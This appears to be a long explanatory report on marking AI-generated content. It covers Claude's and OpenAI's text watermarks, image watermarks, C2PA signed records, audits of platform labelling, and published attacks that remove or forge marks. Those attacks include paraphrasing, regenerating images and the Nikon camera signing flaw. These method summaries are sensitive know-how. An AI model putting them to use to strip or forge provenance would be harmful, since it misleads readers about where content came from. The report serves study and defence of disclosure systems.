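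Proofreading leaves few marked words because the person wrote nearly all of the text. If a model changes 40 words of an 800-word essay and 24 of the 40 are favoured, that is only four more than chance would give. The whole essay would score about 0.3 standard deviations above chance, which is too low to be evidence of a watermark. When a model translates an essay, it chooses every word, so the translation could carry a strong watermark even though every idea in it came from a person.

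### Claude's watermark

Anthropic published an account of Claude's watermark in August 2026, after signing the EU's code of practice on marking AI content. The watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, one of a family of methods that goes back to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. It adds no hidden characters and doesn't identify the user, the organisation or the conversation.

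Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it by region. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, found this puzzling, since the method works while the model is writing and doesn't require a separate model for Europe. A reader replied that the company can't know where a text will end up. Both points are right. OpenAI instead announced in October 2026 that it would watermark ChatGPT's text by default only for users in the EU, while business customers anywhere could switch the feature on. Someone in Canada could then generate an eyewitness report of a flooded street that reaches European readers without a watermark.

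A positive result means Claude was probably involved in the text, but it can't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited someone else's. A negative result doesn't show that a person wrote it, because many models have no watermark, and another company's model would use a different key and perhaps a different method. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that communications staff who have Claude clean up or translate their own press releases could add an AI watermark to them. This risk is real for translations but small for light corrections.

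This ambiguity worried users. According to Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency*, many cancelled their subscriptions, and some feared that others would assume AI had done all the work when it had contributed only a little. A detector that reports only "Claude was probably involved" does little to prevent that assumption.

In August, Anthropic said new models would have the watermark and promised to add it to older ones over the following months. By December 2026, every model on its list could watermark text, from the old Opus 3 to Fable 5.2. Six of the older models may not do so reliably if a developer changes the settings that control how varied the word choices are. Anthropic had also promised a detector "soon", and by December it was running one as a private preview.

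### Does a watermark make the writing worse?

The other complaint about Claude's watermark was that it would spoil the prose. Some critics argue that anything that influences a model's word choices must by definition make the text worse, according to a report by the news site Euractiv summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026).

Dathathri and colleagues tested whether the watermark changes how users rate Gemini's responses. They sent a random fraction of queries to a model with the watermark and an equal number to the same model without it, then compared the feedback on about 20 million responses. With the watermark, the share of thumbs-up ratings was 0.01% higher and the share of thumbs-down ratings was 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

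Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a crude measure, since only some users give them and those users may be judging the facts more than the style. The researchers therefore also ran a controlled comparison in which raters saw watermarked and unwatermarked answers from a small model side by side, for 3,000 questions that called for an explanation. The ratings did not differ significantly for grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. *TextSeal* (2026), which presents a rival watermark, reports a similar result from 6,000 comparisons in five languages.

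A watermark changes which words appear in a given answer, as critics say, but so does any other source of random numbers, and a different choice among the model's own candidates isn't worse on average. The tests don't rule out that watermarking makes answers to the same question more alike, because people judged one answer at a time. That might matter to a novelist asking for 20 opening lines.

In some older methods, the key and the preceding words completely determine the next word, so the same prompt can produce the same text each time. OpenAI designed textGrain partly to avoid this, by leaving some of the choice random. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) compares it with an older method, Gumbel-max, on long, unedited texts of *n* tokens. The comparison depends on the model's uncertainty, meaning the chance that the next token isn't the model's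 favourite. With Gumbel-max, a detector can work as long as uncertainty shrinks more slowly than 1/*n* as texts get longer. With the basic form of textGrain, uncertainty has to shrink more slowly than 1/√*n*, a much stricter condition. The paper also describes a toy scheme that preserves as much randomness and remains detectable where textGrain is not, so the loss comes from textGrain's particular construction. These results are about very long texts, and OpenAI says textGrain matched or beat the other methods it tested, though it has given no figures.

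Two chairs of the EU code's drafting also rejected the complaint. Kalina Bontcheva, a professor of text analytics at the University of Sheffield, told Euractiv that quality suffers only in very short texts. She said the drafters had discussed the threshold with major AI companies and set it at 200 tokens. Dino Pedreschi, a computer scientist at the University of Pisa, agreed with her. Quality probably suffers in short texts because they offer so few word choices that a detectable watermark would have to influence each one much more strongly. The threshold also fits the evidence on detection, since OpenAI's detector already missed a fifth of psychology passages at 200 tokens.

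### Pictures and sound

Google also uses the name SynthID for its image, audio and video watermarks, and OpenAI began adding SynthID to its images in May 2026. The software adds the pattern to text while the model is writing. Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) explains that it alters images after they are finished.

A picture has far more places to hide a pattern than a text does. Suppose the picture of the flooded street is 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. In a simple textbook scheme, a secret key picks about half the pixels, and the software makes those one step brighter and the rest one step darker, a change too small to see. The detector adds up the brightness of each group and subtracts the second total from the first. Without a watermark, the result would be near zero, with a standard deviation of about 50,000 if individual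 pixels typically vary by 50 steps. The watermark adds a million, which is 20 standard deviations. A quarter of the picture would still give 10 standard deviations, provided the detector could align the pattern with the remaining piece.

Current systems generally use trained neural networks to add and find the pattern, which helps it survive compression and resizing. A picture's watermark can also serve as a soft binding to a signed record. In audio, software can make similar tiny changes to the sound wave where louder sounds mask them. OpenAI warns that compression, cropping and noise can still degrade a watermark, and that its tool may find nothing in an audio clip that is too short.

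### Who can run the detector

Readers of the eyewitness report learn nothing from its watermark unless someone with the key runs a detector and reports the result. Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people have no way to test for Claude's watermark. A signed record, by contrast, can be read with any tool that supports the standard.

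| What someone wants to check | Who can check it |
|---|---|
| Text for Claude's watermark | Regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups that apply, and some businesses checking their own output |
| Text for OpenAI's watermark | Researchers and expert organisations that OpenAI approves |
| Images and audio for OpenAI's marks | Anyone |
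| Files for Claude's signed records | Anyone |

OpenAI keeps its text detector off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives", according to Rijo. Treating text differently from images is reasonable, since a picture usually carries much more evidence than a paragraph. A public text detector would also attract people who want to use its results against others, such as a teacher who suspects a student of using AI for a 150-word homework assignment. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector* (2024) reports that OpenAI held back an earlier text watermark in 2024, partly because it might unfairly affect people who use ChatGPT to improve their English.

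Security is another reason to keep a watermark detector private. With an open detector, someone could rewrite a text and retest it until the watermark disappeared, or search for wording that falsely tests positive. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) describes both kinds of attack, which the researchers tried on their own versions of watermarks. None of these attacks works if the company keeps its detector private.

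Restricting access to detectors also has drawbacks. An educational organisation can apply to check a student's essay for Claude's watermark, but the student can't independently repeat the test. Outsiders find it harder to measure how often a detector is wrong. A fact-checker who has to try several companies' detectors on the flood report runs a greater risk of a false alarm. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human-written texts, and their errors are independent, at least one detector will flag nearly 10% of those texts.

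*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* proposes a possible compromise between public and private detection, in which a text carries two sets of watermark evidence, each with its own key. The company would let anyone test for the first key through a public detector and would keep the second private. In the experiments, a private test with both keys caught most of the forgeries that had passed the public detector, and public access made removal only slightly easier. But the public would still see only the first result, so disputed cases would go back to the company.

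*DHMark* (2026) aims for what it calls public verifiability, meaning that anyone can check a watermark but only the company can create a valid one, as with a digital signature. It also describes a method in which the company runs a private detector and uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it ran the detector correctly, without revealing the key. That could help the student by at least showing that the company hadn't made up the result. The proof wouldn't show that the student had let Claude write the essay, since the watermark might come from a translation.

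Even perfectly secure public detectors would be little use to someone scrolling through a feed, who is unlikely to copy every post into ten tools. If the AI companies gave the platform access to their detectors, it could test each post automatically and show readers the result as a label beside it.

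## Labels that platforms add

To label the picture of the flooded street automatically, a platform's software has to find a sign of AI use in the file and recognise what it means. The platform then decides whether the sign warrants a label and where the label should go. Disclosure can fail at any of these steps, even if the file arrives with its record intact.

A generator can write the value "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" in a file's ordinary metadata or in a signed provenance record, and software that checks one may not check the other. IPTC (2026) used test results from March 2026 to infer which of the two each platform checked. Meta AI put the value in ordinary metadata, while OpenAI and Google put it in signed records. Instagram seemed to read only the ordinary metadata and LinkedIn only the signed records, so LinkedIn labelled everything from OpenAI and Google but missed Meta's images.

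Software that finds the value must also be able to interpret the record around it. Pinterest checked both places, but OpenAI and Google used different versions of the C2PA specification, and Pinterest recognised only OpenAI's simpler records. IPTC recommends that AI companies write the value in both places.

Labels are hard to word because a signal may mean that AI made the whole picture or only that it removed a lamp post. In May 2024 Meta began labelling content "Made with AI", including content with only minor AI edits. This surprised many creators, according to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*. Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which fits both cases but is less informative about either. A platform may also read a signal and display no label. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told the online publication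 Indicator in 2025 that platforms sometimes use C2PA data only internally.

### Four sources of a label

Besides signals in the file, a platform can rely on the creator's declaration, its own knowledge of what its AI tools have made, or a classifier, which is software that estimates from the picture or sound itself whether AI was involved.

Creators usually know how they made a post, but someone who wants to pass off the flooded street as a photograph won't declare it. The rules also leave gaps. *Drowning in AI Slop* compares four platforms' policies as of August 2026. TikTok and YouTube required creators to declare realistic AI content, while X offered an optional label. Instagram required a declaration for realistic video and audio but not for still images, so posting the flooded street there undeclared wouldn't have broken that rule. Meta extended the requirement to photorealistic images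 on 2 December, effective immediately, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026).

A platform should be able to label what its own tools make easily, but if a user saves the result and uploads it later, the platform has to rely on a mark in the file. In October 2025, Indicator found that Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

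A classifier can detect an AI picture that has no mark and whose creator hasn't disclosed it, but it can also flag a genuine photograph because of how it looks. YouTube began using "new internal signals" in May 2026, according to its *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026). If a creator hasn't specified whether a video uses AI and the system detects significant photorealistic AI use, YouTube adds a label. The announcement doesn't explain how the system works or how often it is wrong. Hutchinson's *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (2026) reports that X was testing automatic detection of AI posts in November.

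Creators can dispute some of these labels more easily than others.

| Source of the label | Main errors | Can a YouTube creator remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Creator's declaration | Missing if the creator forgets, doesn't know the rule or wants to deceive | Yes |
| Platform's own AI tools | Missing if someone saves the content and uploads it again without its mark | No |
| Provenance signal in the file | Missing if the signal is absent or unreadable; may exaggerate a small edit | No, if a C2PA record shows that the content is fully AI-made |
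| Classifier | Misses convincing fakes and flags some genuine media | Yes |

YouTube makes its most reliable labels permanent and lets creators change the rest. This protects creators when YouTube guesses wrong, but presumably it also lets a deceiver remove a correct label from a fake that has no other mark.

Under Meta's stricter new rule, the company limits a post's reach when its systems detect realistic AI content that the creator hasn't declared. It also notifies the creator, who can either declare the AI use or request a review (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*). Instagram concedes that its systems "may not always get this right", and Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, expects more false positives. Someone whose real photograph is flagged might falsely declare AI use if that seems quicker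 than waiting for a review, though the rule is too new for anyone to know how often this happens.

### Testing files with known origins

*Drowning in AI Slop* reports the most recent test of automatic labelling. The researchers asked ten popular AI tools for a hyperrealistic image and a video of a person walking down the street. Some tools could make only one of the two, which left 17 files. On 21 September 2026, the researchers posted the files publicly on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, using an empty account with the standard settings. They checked for automatic labels 24 hours later.

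| Platform | Uploads with an automatic label | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 82% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 59% |
| X | 7 of 17 | 41% |
| YouTube (videos only) | 5 of 8 | 63% |
| All four | 36 of 59 | 61% |

Missing marks explain little of the shortfall, because 15 of the 17 files had at least one machine-readable mark before upload. The other two came from Luma and had only a visible logo. Without Luma's files, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads, or 65%.

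The kind of mark seems to have mattered more. Eleven files had a signed provenance record that a public C2PA tool could read, and the platforms labelled 28 of their 38 uploads (74%). They labelled only 8 of the 21 uploads of the other files (38%). All four platforms labelled everything from Google's Gemini, whose files had metadata, a signed record and a SynthID watermark. They labelled one of the seven uploads from Kling AI, whose files had ordinary metadata and a visible logo.

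Even a readable record did not guarantee a label. TikTok and YouTube both list C2PA metadata among their detection methods, but TikTok missed both of OpenAI's files and YouTube missed OpenAI's video, although both files had valid signed records. Instagram labelled Luma's image and YouTube labelled Luma's video, even though the researchers had found no machine-readable mark in either. Those platforms must have used other evidence, perhaps a classifier or the logo.

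The test used at most one image and one video from each tool, so a single odd file could noticeably change a platform's score. It also gave each tool equal weight, however many people use it, so 61% is not an estimate of the share of all AI uploads that get a label. Posting everything from one new account within a short period may also have affected the results.

### Deepfakes in ordinary feeds

The same researchers also looked at what people post. At the end of August 2026, they used new accounts to search the four platforms for 15 words connected with public risks, such as "war", "storm" and "trump", and for five AI terms, such as "deepfake" and "madewithai". After filtering, they had 10,722 posts. They examined a random sample of 500 by hand, 400 from the risk searches and 100 from the AI searches.

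Their broad definition of a deepfake followed the European Commission's guidance. It covered any realistic generated or manipulated content that would look authentic to a viewer with little digital experience who watched it once. The scene had to be plausible but didn't need to show a real person or event, so the flooded street would count. They found 75 deepfakes, 43 of them in the posts from the risk searches. Only 14 of those 43 (33%) had a platform label. The rate for individual platforms ranged from 20% to 50%, based on about ten deepfakes each.

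The deepfakes that were still online and had view counts had a median of 160,000 views and an average of 8 million, so a few posts had very large audiences. These figures include labelled deepfakes and the ones from the AI searches, so they don't measure how many people saw an unlabelled fake.

Other disclosures didn't make up for missing platform labels. Only one of the 43 deepfakes had an AI term in its caption. In the whole sample, 31 of 141 AI-generated or computer-rendered posts had a visible sign in the content itself, such as a logo or the word "AI". Of those 31, 25 also had a platform label, a mention in the caption or both. In 14 of the 31, the only sign in the content was a small Gemini symbol in a corner, which many viewers might not recognise.

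With only 43 cases, the true labelling rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 47%, even if they were a random sample of deepfakes on these topics. The keywords and each platform's recommendations determined what the researchers saw, so the cases are not a random sample of everything on the platforms. Identifying deepfakes also requires some judgement. Before discussing their differences, pairs of researchers agreed about 84% of the time on whether a post was a deepfake.

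The researchers counted a post as AI-made only if they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts that they had marked as unclear or as showing no signs of AI had a platform label, perhaps because the platform or the creator had evidence that wasn't visible in the picture.

### Why feeds have lower coverage than tests

The gap between 61% and 33% is wider than it looks, because the upload test counted only automatic labels while the feed count also included labels that creators had added. Still, the two figures measure different things. In the test, each file went straight from the generator to the platform, but a picture in a feed may first have passed through an editing app, a messaging service and another platform. Its maker may also have used a tool that adds no mark, or deliberately removed the mark.

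Suppose half of all deepfakes reach a platform without a usable mark and nobody declares any of them. A platform that labels 65% of the marked files and none of the others would label about 33% overall, the same as the rate in the feeds. The audit doesn't show the real proportion, but lost marks on that scale would be enough to explain the result.

The researchers also found deepfake segments hidden inside longer compilation videos, where a record for the original clip is unlikely to have survived the editing. By contrast, posts from the AI searches were much more likely to have a label. People who tag a post "madewithai" have little reason to hide its origin, so they may be more willing to declare it and less likely to remove a mark. The tag may also have helped the platforms' detection systems.

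### Labels behind a click

Some labels are hard to see. *Drowning in AI Slop* reports that in its full set of 10,722 posts, about 40% of Instagram's AI labels and 18% of YouTube's appeared only in the post's description, which takes one or two clicks to open. TikTok and X showed all of their labels directly.

A label may be in the description on purpose. Under the design YouTube introduced in May 2026, realistic AI content gets a label directly below an ordinary video or on top of a Short, YouTube's short vertical format. Unrealistic, animated or slightly altered content gets only a note in the expanded description. This puts the prominent label on the videos most likely to fool someone, provided the system correctly identifies the realistic ones. The audit's figures don't show how many of the hidden labels were on cartoons and how many were on convincing fakes.

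Meta's statistics suggest that few people look for details. Its *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports that during 29 days in October 2024, Instagram displayed the "AI info" label more than a trillion times and users clicked or otherwise acted on it more than 60 million times, or about once for every 17,000 displays. The rate on Facebook was similar, at roughly one in 15,000. People may not need to click a label they can already read, and Meta counts a display whenever the label appears, even if no one notices it. But with so few clicks on visible labels, a platform can't expect many people to open a description just to check for a label.

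Placement can also differ between versions of the same service. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) found that in June 2025 Instagram's official AI label appeared in its app but not on its website. By August 2026 the website had it too.

### From 2025 to 2026

Platforms labelled much less a year earlier. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes an October 2025 test using a video from OpenAI's Sora, with Content Credentials that identified it as AI-generated. All eight platforms removed the Content Credentials. Only YouTube disclosed anything, and its label, "Altered or synthetic content", appeared in the description and did not mention AI.

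That was a single video, but a much larger test produced similar results. Also in October 2025, Indicator reported that it had published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or about a third. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool.

When Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 items from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. All four had improved, but Instagram had not, and it labelled only 15 of 105 items.

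Six months later, Instagram had the highest rate in the upload test. The choice of files may explain some of that change, but in September Instagram labelled all 11 files that had readable signed records. In March, according to IPTC, it was not reading such records. The simplest explanation is that Instagram started reading them in between. YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI in March but missed OpenAI's one video in September. That video came from OpenAI's developer site, which may have affected the result.

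Platforms have also come to rely less on creators to label AI content. *Drowning in AI Slop* cites an August 2025 study of TikTok accounts that mass-produce AI content, which found that TikTok had labelled 1% of the posts and creators had labelled 30%. In the 2026 data, creators added 37% of the AI labels on TikTok and 42% of those on Instagram, and most of the rest were automatic. YouTube's labelling rate rose sharply for videos uploaded from July 2026 onwards, soon after it introduced its detection system. More AI uploads could also explain part of that rise, since nobody knows how many unlabelled videos were AI-made.

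These figures come from the largest platforms, and smaller ones may do less. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined the published policies of 40 popular social media platforms in spring 2025. Just over two thirds had explicit rules on AI content, but fewer than half had measures for labelling it.

### What a platform can change later

A platform can revise its labels after publication, unlike a label burned into a picture. Meta replaced "Made with AI" with "AI info" without anyone having to edit the pictures. Meta changed the label again in September 2024 so that it would look less like a penalty for photographers who had used AI to adjust a real photo, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024).

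A platform can also translate a label for each viewer. WHYY's *Meta will start labeling AI-generated images on Instagram and Facebook* reports that Meta planned from the start to display its labels in several languages. Someone who posts the flooded street with a burned-in English label can't translate it for a reader in Brazil.

Once a platform identifies a fake, it can also label copies that other users have posted. After a case about a misleadingly edited video of President Biden, Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's moderation decisions, recommended that Meta label all identical instances across its platforms. Software could find these copies by their digital fingerprints. The audit found that recommendation systems still surface old posts, so even late labels can be useful.

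The same flexibility lets a company weaken or remove a label overnight. The consequences of a label can also change quickly. Instagram introduced an account-level "AI creator" label in May 2026 and said that using it would not affect how its algorithm distributed posts. Later that year, Instagram told accounts with an AI-generated persona to add a new "AI-generated profile" label or stop being recommended, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*.

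A platform has no control over content after it leaves the platform. After its upload test, *Drowning in AI Slop* repeated its checks on whatever could be downloaded from each platform and found that most of the original signals were gone. The exceptions were marks that OpenAI's and Google's own tools could still detect, presumably watermarks.

Those watermarks help only if the next platform checks for them. None of the four platforms lists watermark detection among its methods, although Instagram's phrase "industry-standard AI signals" might include it.

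TikTok was the only platform in the test that consistently wrote its own AI label into downloaded files, both as metadata and in a form that a C2PA tool could read. YouTube left C2PA signals in some downloads. If someone uploads one of these files to another platform, that platform can check for the label or signals, but a screenshot doesn't preserve them.

### Why platforms miss so much

Some of the reasons platforms fail to label AI content are well documented. AI companies write their signals in different formats, platforms read different subsets of them, and some marks are lost before platforms can read them. In its second audit, Indicator found that whether a post was labeled depended partly on which device it uploaded from. This looks more like patchy engineering than deliberate policy, because a company that wanted to hide AI content would have no obvious reason to treat phones and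 computers differently.

Platforms also have good reason to avoid wrong labels. Meta changed the wording of its label after creators objected, and YouTube lets people overrule its detection system. A cautious company might accept missing more fakes to make fewer false accusations, but neither company has published figures showing how it makes this tradeoff.

Claims about the platforms' motives are more speculative. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at UC Berkeley, told Indicator that the first audit suggested AI disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms". Brendan Quinn of IPTC said that the platforms had the talent to implement C2PA immediately and lacked only the will. Both are informed opinions, but neither is evidence of what happened inside the companies. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok told Indicator that labelling was a work in progress.

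Platforms could also have a financial motive for leaving AI content unlabelled. They may earn less if labels reduce engagement, and some promote their own AI tools. None of the tests shows that a company left content unlabelled for this reason. In September 2026, all four platforms labelled the test files from their own company's tools, which would be unlikely if they were trying to conceal those products. The results fit better with platforms putting less effort into labelling files from other companies' tools. X, for example, labelled both files from its own Grok but missed those from CapCut and Meta AI.

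Outsiders can't tell from the data that platforms publish how often they label AI content or how often they get a label wrong. The EU has a public database of moderation decisions, but it has no filter for labels. According to *Drowning in AI Slop*, only Instagram and X appear to use the database's category for synthetic media. Instagram's entries in that category are almost all removals or demotions, not labels. Claire Leibowicz of Partnership on AI wants companies to disclose the specific technical obstacles they face, which would make it easier to distinguish a platform that can't label a file from one that hasn't tried.

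## Removing a disclosure and forging one

An AI-generated image of a flooded street may reach a second platform without its disclosure. A screenshot may have dropped the disclosure by accident, or a user may have removed it on purpose, and the file can look the same either way. A disclosure can also be false, such as an AI watermark on a genuine photograph of a flood, and this benefits different people than a missing disclosure does.

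| Failure | Example | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental loss | A messaging app discards the record when someone forwards the picture | Nobody plans it, but it helps anyone who later passes the picture off as real |
| Deliberate removal | Someone strips the AI marks and posts the picture as news | Deceivers, and people who fear being judged for using AI |
| False mark of AI origin | Someone adds an AI watermark to a real flood photograph | Anyone the photograph embarrasses, or who wants to blame an AI company |
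| False proof of authenticity | An AI picture of a flooded house carries a camera's valid signature | Propagandists and fraudsters, such as someone making a false insurance claim |

### Visible labels and metadata

Removing a burned-in label takes little skill. A user can crop it out or have an editing tool paint over it. OpenAI's video app Sora 2, released in autumn 2025, put a visible logo on its videos that moved around the frame, so cropping didn't work. Websites offering to remove it appeared soon afterwards. The movement can also make the logo easier to remove, because whatever it covers in one frame is often visible in the next. Forging a burned-in label is even easier than removing one, since anyone can type the words.

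A screenshot doesn't keep an image's metadata, and sending the file itself often removes it too. In Goedecke's example, an image loses its signed record when someone downloads it, sends it as a Facebook message and downloads it again. Most images online have passed through a social media service at least once, so an image whose record was deleted on purpose doesn't stand out.

A signed record can fail when nobody has changed the file. Golaszewski and colleagues describe an image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State. Its record passed the checks in January 2025 but failed them a year later. They attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. By comparison, US law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months.

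### Removing a watermark from a picture

Developers usually test image watermarks against compression, cropping, blur and noise. *Exploring Weaknesses of Generative Image Watermarks against Latent Frequency Masking* (2026) calls these tests necessary but warns that a watermark can pass them all and still fail against someone trying to remove it. One family of attacks slightly alters the picture, then uses a generative AI model to rebuild it. The model restores visible details such as the cars and brown water, but nothing makes it restore the invisible watermark.

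*MarkNull* (2026) reports attacks on Google's SynthID watermark in 20 images generated by Imagen 3. After the attacks, the researchers asked Gemini whether each image still had a watermark. SynthID resisted one kind of attack but failed badly against more advanced ones. The sample is small, and the researchers had to rely on Gemini's answers because Google doesn't publish the detection software. Still, the result is evidence that deployed watermarks are vulnerable, not just experimental ones.

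A second watermark can also erase the first. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) tested 48 pairings of one watermark against another, using attacks that required no special skill. Where software had added the first watermark to a finished picture, applying the same method again removed it. Watermarks built in during generation failed when the researchers added a particular watermark designed for finished pictures.

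This could plausibly happen by accident too. An editing app that adds its own watermark to every picture it exports might erase the image generator's watermark. A detector would then trace the picture to the app's maker, and the company behind the generator might find no sign that its tool had made it.

But removing a watermark can leave statistical traces of its own. In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) tested detectors for these traces. With a false-positive target of 1%, the detectors recognised at least 99% of the pictures that had been through a removal attack. The researchers also assessed 750 outputs from five attacks individually, and only one output had lost its watermark, kept its quality and escaped detection.

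These figures are impressive, but each detector was built for a particular attack, and a platform won't know which attack someone used. Goonatilake and Ateniese also show that removal without a trace is possible in principle. Where there is a trace, it proves only that someone ran the picture through removal software, which they could also do to a genuine photograph.

### Rewriting a watermarked text

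Three 2026 studies tested how well SynthID-Text survives rewriting, and their results look contradictory.

- *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) found that paraphrasing removed the watermark from 58 of the 59 texts in which the detector had first found it.
- In *SAMark* (2026), detection fell from at least 99% to between 23% and 53%, depending on the attack, with a false-positive rate of 1%.
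- In *Vaporizer* (2026), the most effective attack, also a paraphrase, succeeded only 14% of the time.

Much of the difference probably comes from the watermark's initial strength and how thoroughly the software rewrote the text. In the first study, the detector found only 20% of the watermarked texts before any paraphrasing, so even the texts it found may have been close to the threshold, where a small loss is enough to hide a watermark. The study used an open-source toolkit's version of the watermark, and the company's own settings may perform better. Its results are strong evidence against using such a setup in court but weaker evidence about Gemini.

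Scattered edits do so much damage to SynthID-Text's signal because the software computes the scores for each token from the four tokens before it. A token keeps its signal only if it and the previous four are all unchanged. If someone changes one token in four at random, the chance of that is 0.75 to the fifth power, or about 24%. In the simplified scheme described earlier, an 800-word text scored 5.7 standard deviations above chance. Losing 76% of the signal would reduce that to about 1.3, slightly less than an unedited 50-word text would score. Rewriting a quarter of the text in one block would do far less harm, because the rest would keep its signal.

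OpenAI's text watermark has a similar weakness, as the drop to 17% detection that Rijo reported shows.

Researchers can make a text watermark harder to remove by tying it to the meaning of sentences, which a paraphrase is supposed to preserve. *SAMark* takes this approach, and its detection rate stayed nearly constant as attacks grew stronger, while SynthID-Text's fell from 23.8% to 10.4%. Some meaning-based methods require the model to do extra work to produce each text, according to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026).

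### The case that no watermark can resist everyone

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, argue that better designs can't solve the problem completely. They define a strong watermark as one that an attacker with realistic computing power can't erase without significantly lowering the quality of the content. They prove that such a watermark is impossible if certain assumptions hold. Applied to the eyewitness report of the flood, the argument goes roughly as follows:

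1. The attacker can judge whether a changed version of the report is still as good as the original.
2. The attacker can make small random changes, and a reasonable share of them do no harm. The attacker keeps those and undoes the rest.
3. A long enough series of harmless changes can lead from the original to practically any other good version of the report.
4. A useful detector rarely flags text written without the key, so it flags very few of all the possible good versions.
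5. After enough changes, the attacker therefore has what amounts to a random good version, and the detector is unlikely to flag it.

Suppose the report has 40 places where either of two words would do equally well, which allows about a trillion versions, and the watermark makes the model more likely to choose certain words. An attacker who keeps picking a place at random and flipping a coin between the two words will need about 170 picks, on average, to reach every place at least once. Every choice is then random, so a detector that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary texts will flag about 1% of reports treated this way. The attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge of how the watermark works.

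Zhang and colleagues used one attack of this kind against three text watermarks and against image watermarks. It removed all of them with only minor loss of quality.

The third premise is the easiest to doubt. Swapping words won't change the order in which the report tells the events, so a watermark in the structure or meaning might survive. To remove it, the attacker would need to make larger changes, which would take a stronger AI model. The first premise can also fail, for example if the attacker can't tell whether a change has added a mistake to a technical document. But Zhang and colleagues expect their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as AI models improve, and *SAMark*'s good results against a set of known attacks don't refute the argument, because a different attack could still succeed.

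Despite the proof, watermarks are still useful against people who don't try to remove them. Someone who pastes a chatbot's answer straight into a post won't make hundreds of small changes and check each one. A determined deceiver can often avoid that work by using a model that adds no watermark. In the earlier feed of 1,000 items, watermarks could therefore help a platform label most of the 270 harmless AI items, but would help much less with the 30 meant to deceive.

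### Forging a watermark

Removing a watermark hides that a picture is AI-made, while copying one onto a real picture makes it look AI-made. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025) presents an attack that can do either with a single watermarked image, which anyone can get from a public image generator. Earlier attacks often needed many examples or access to the watermarking system.

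A watermark is easier to forge if it uses the same pattern in every picture. *Reject and Report* (2026) explains that an attacker can average many watermarked pictures until their contents blur together and the pattern stands out. "Undetectable" watermarks avoid this because nobody can tell marked pictures from unmarked ones without the key. However, the paper reports that one such scheme accepted up to 46% of forgeries in which an attacker used a watermarked picture as the starting point for a different one.

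The forgeries that this scheme rejected had lost their watermark, so they looked like any other unmarked picture, and the company would not know that anyone was attacking its watermark. *Reject and Report* proposes a detector that recognises failed forgeries and reports them, so that the company can change its keys or warn platforms.

Forgery is also possible with text, and a sturdier watermark can make it easier. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites work by Pang and colleagues on this tradeoff. Suppose Claude writes that a flood injured nobody, and someone changes the sentence to say that it killed three people. A watermark designed to survive small edits will survive this one, and a detector will still link the text to Claude. By contrast, a signed record no longer verifies if anyone changes a single word, which makes it easy to lose but hard to attach to something else.

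A detector can wrongly flag text even when nobody has forged a watermark. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, the SynthID-Text detector wrongly flagged 5.4% of human-written texts. A student accused on that basis would have trouble showing whether the cause was chance, a forgery or Claude's help with a translation.

### Cameras that signed pictures they never took

In the attacks researchers have demonstrated on signed records, the attacker gets a trusted device to sign something it shouldn't, rather than breaking the mathematics of the signature.

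Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera in August 2025. Heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* reports that within days Adam Horshack, a member of the photography forum DPReview, used the camera's multiple-exposure function to make it sign a picture from a different camera. He used the same flaw to get a valid signature on an AI image. Nikon suspended the service and later revoked every certificate it had issued.

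The revocation also affected honest photographers. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that the credentials on all pictures from that period no longer prove where the pictures came from. Nikon had no simple way to separate genuine pictures from any forgeries, because their signatures were equally valid.

The revocation didn't reliably stop the forgeries either. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), Horshack's images failed validation when he set the software to check for revoked certificates, but the available tools didn't do this by default. Golaszewski and colleagues found that more than six months after the revocation, Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature on the AI image as valid. Another approved tool, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid,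 but neither tool mentioned the revocation.

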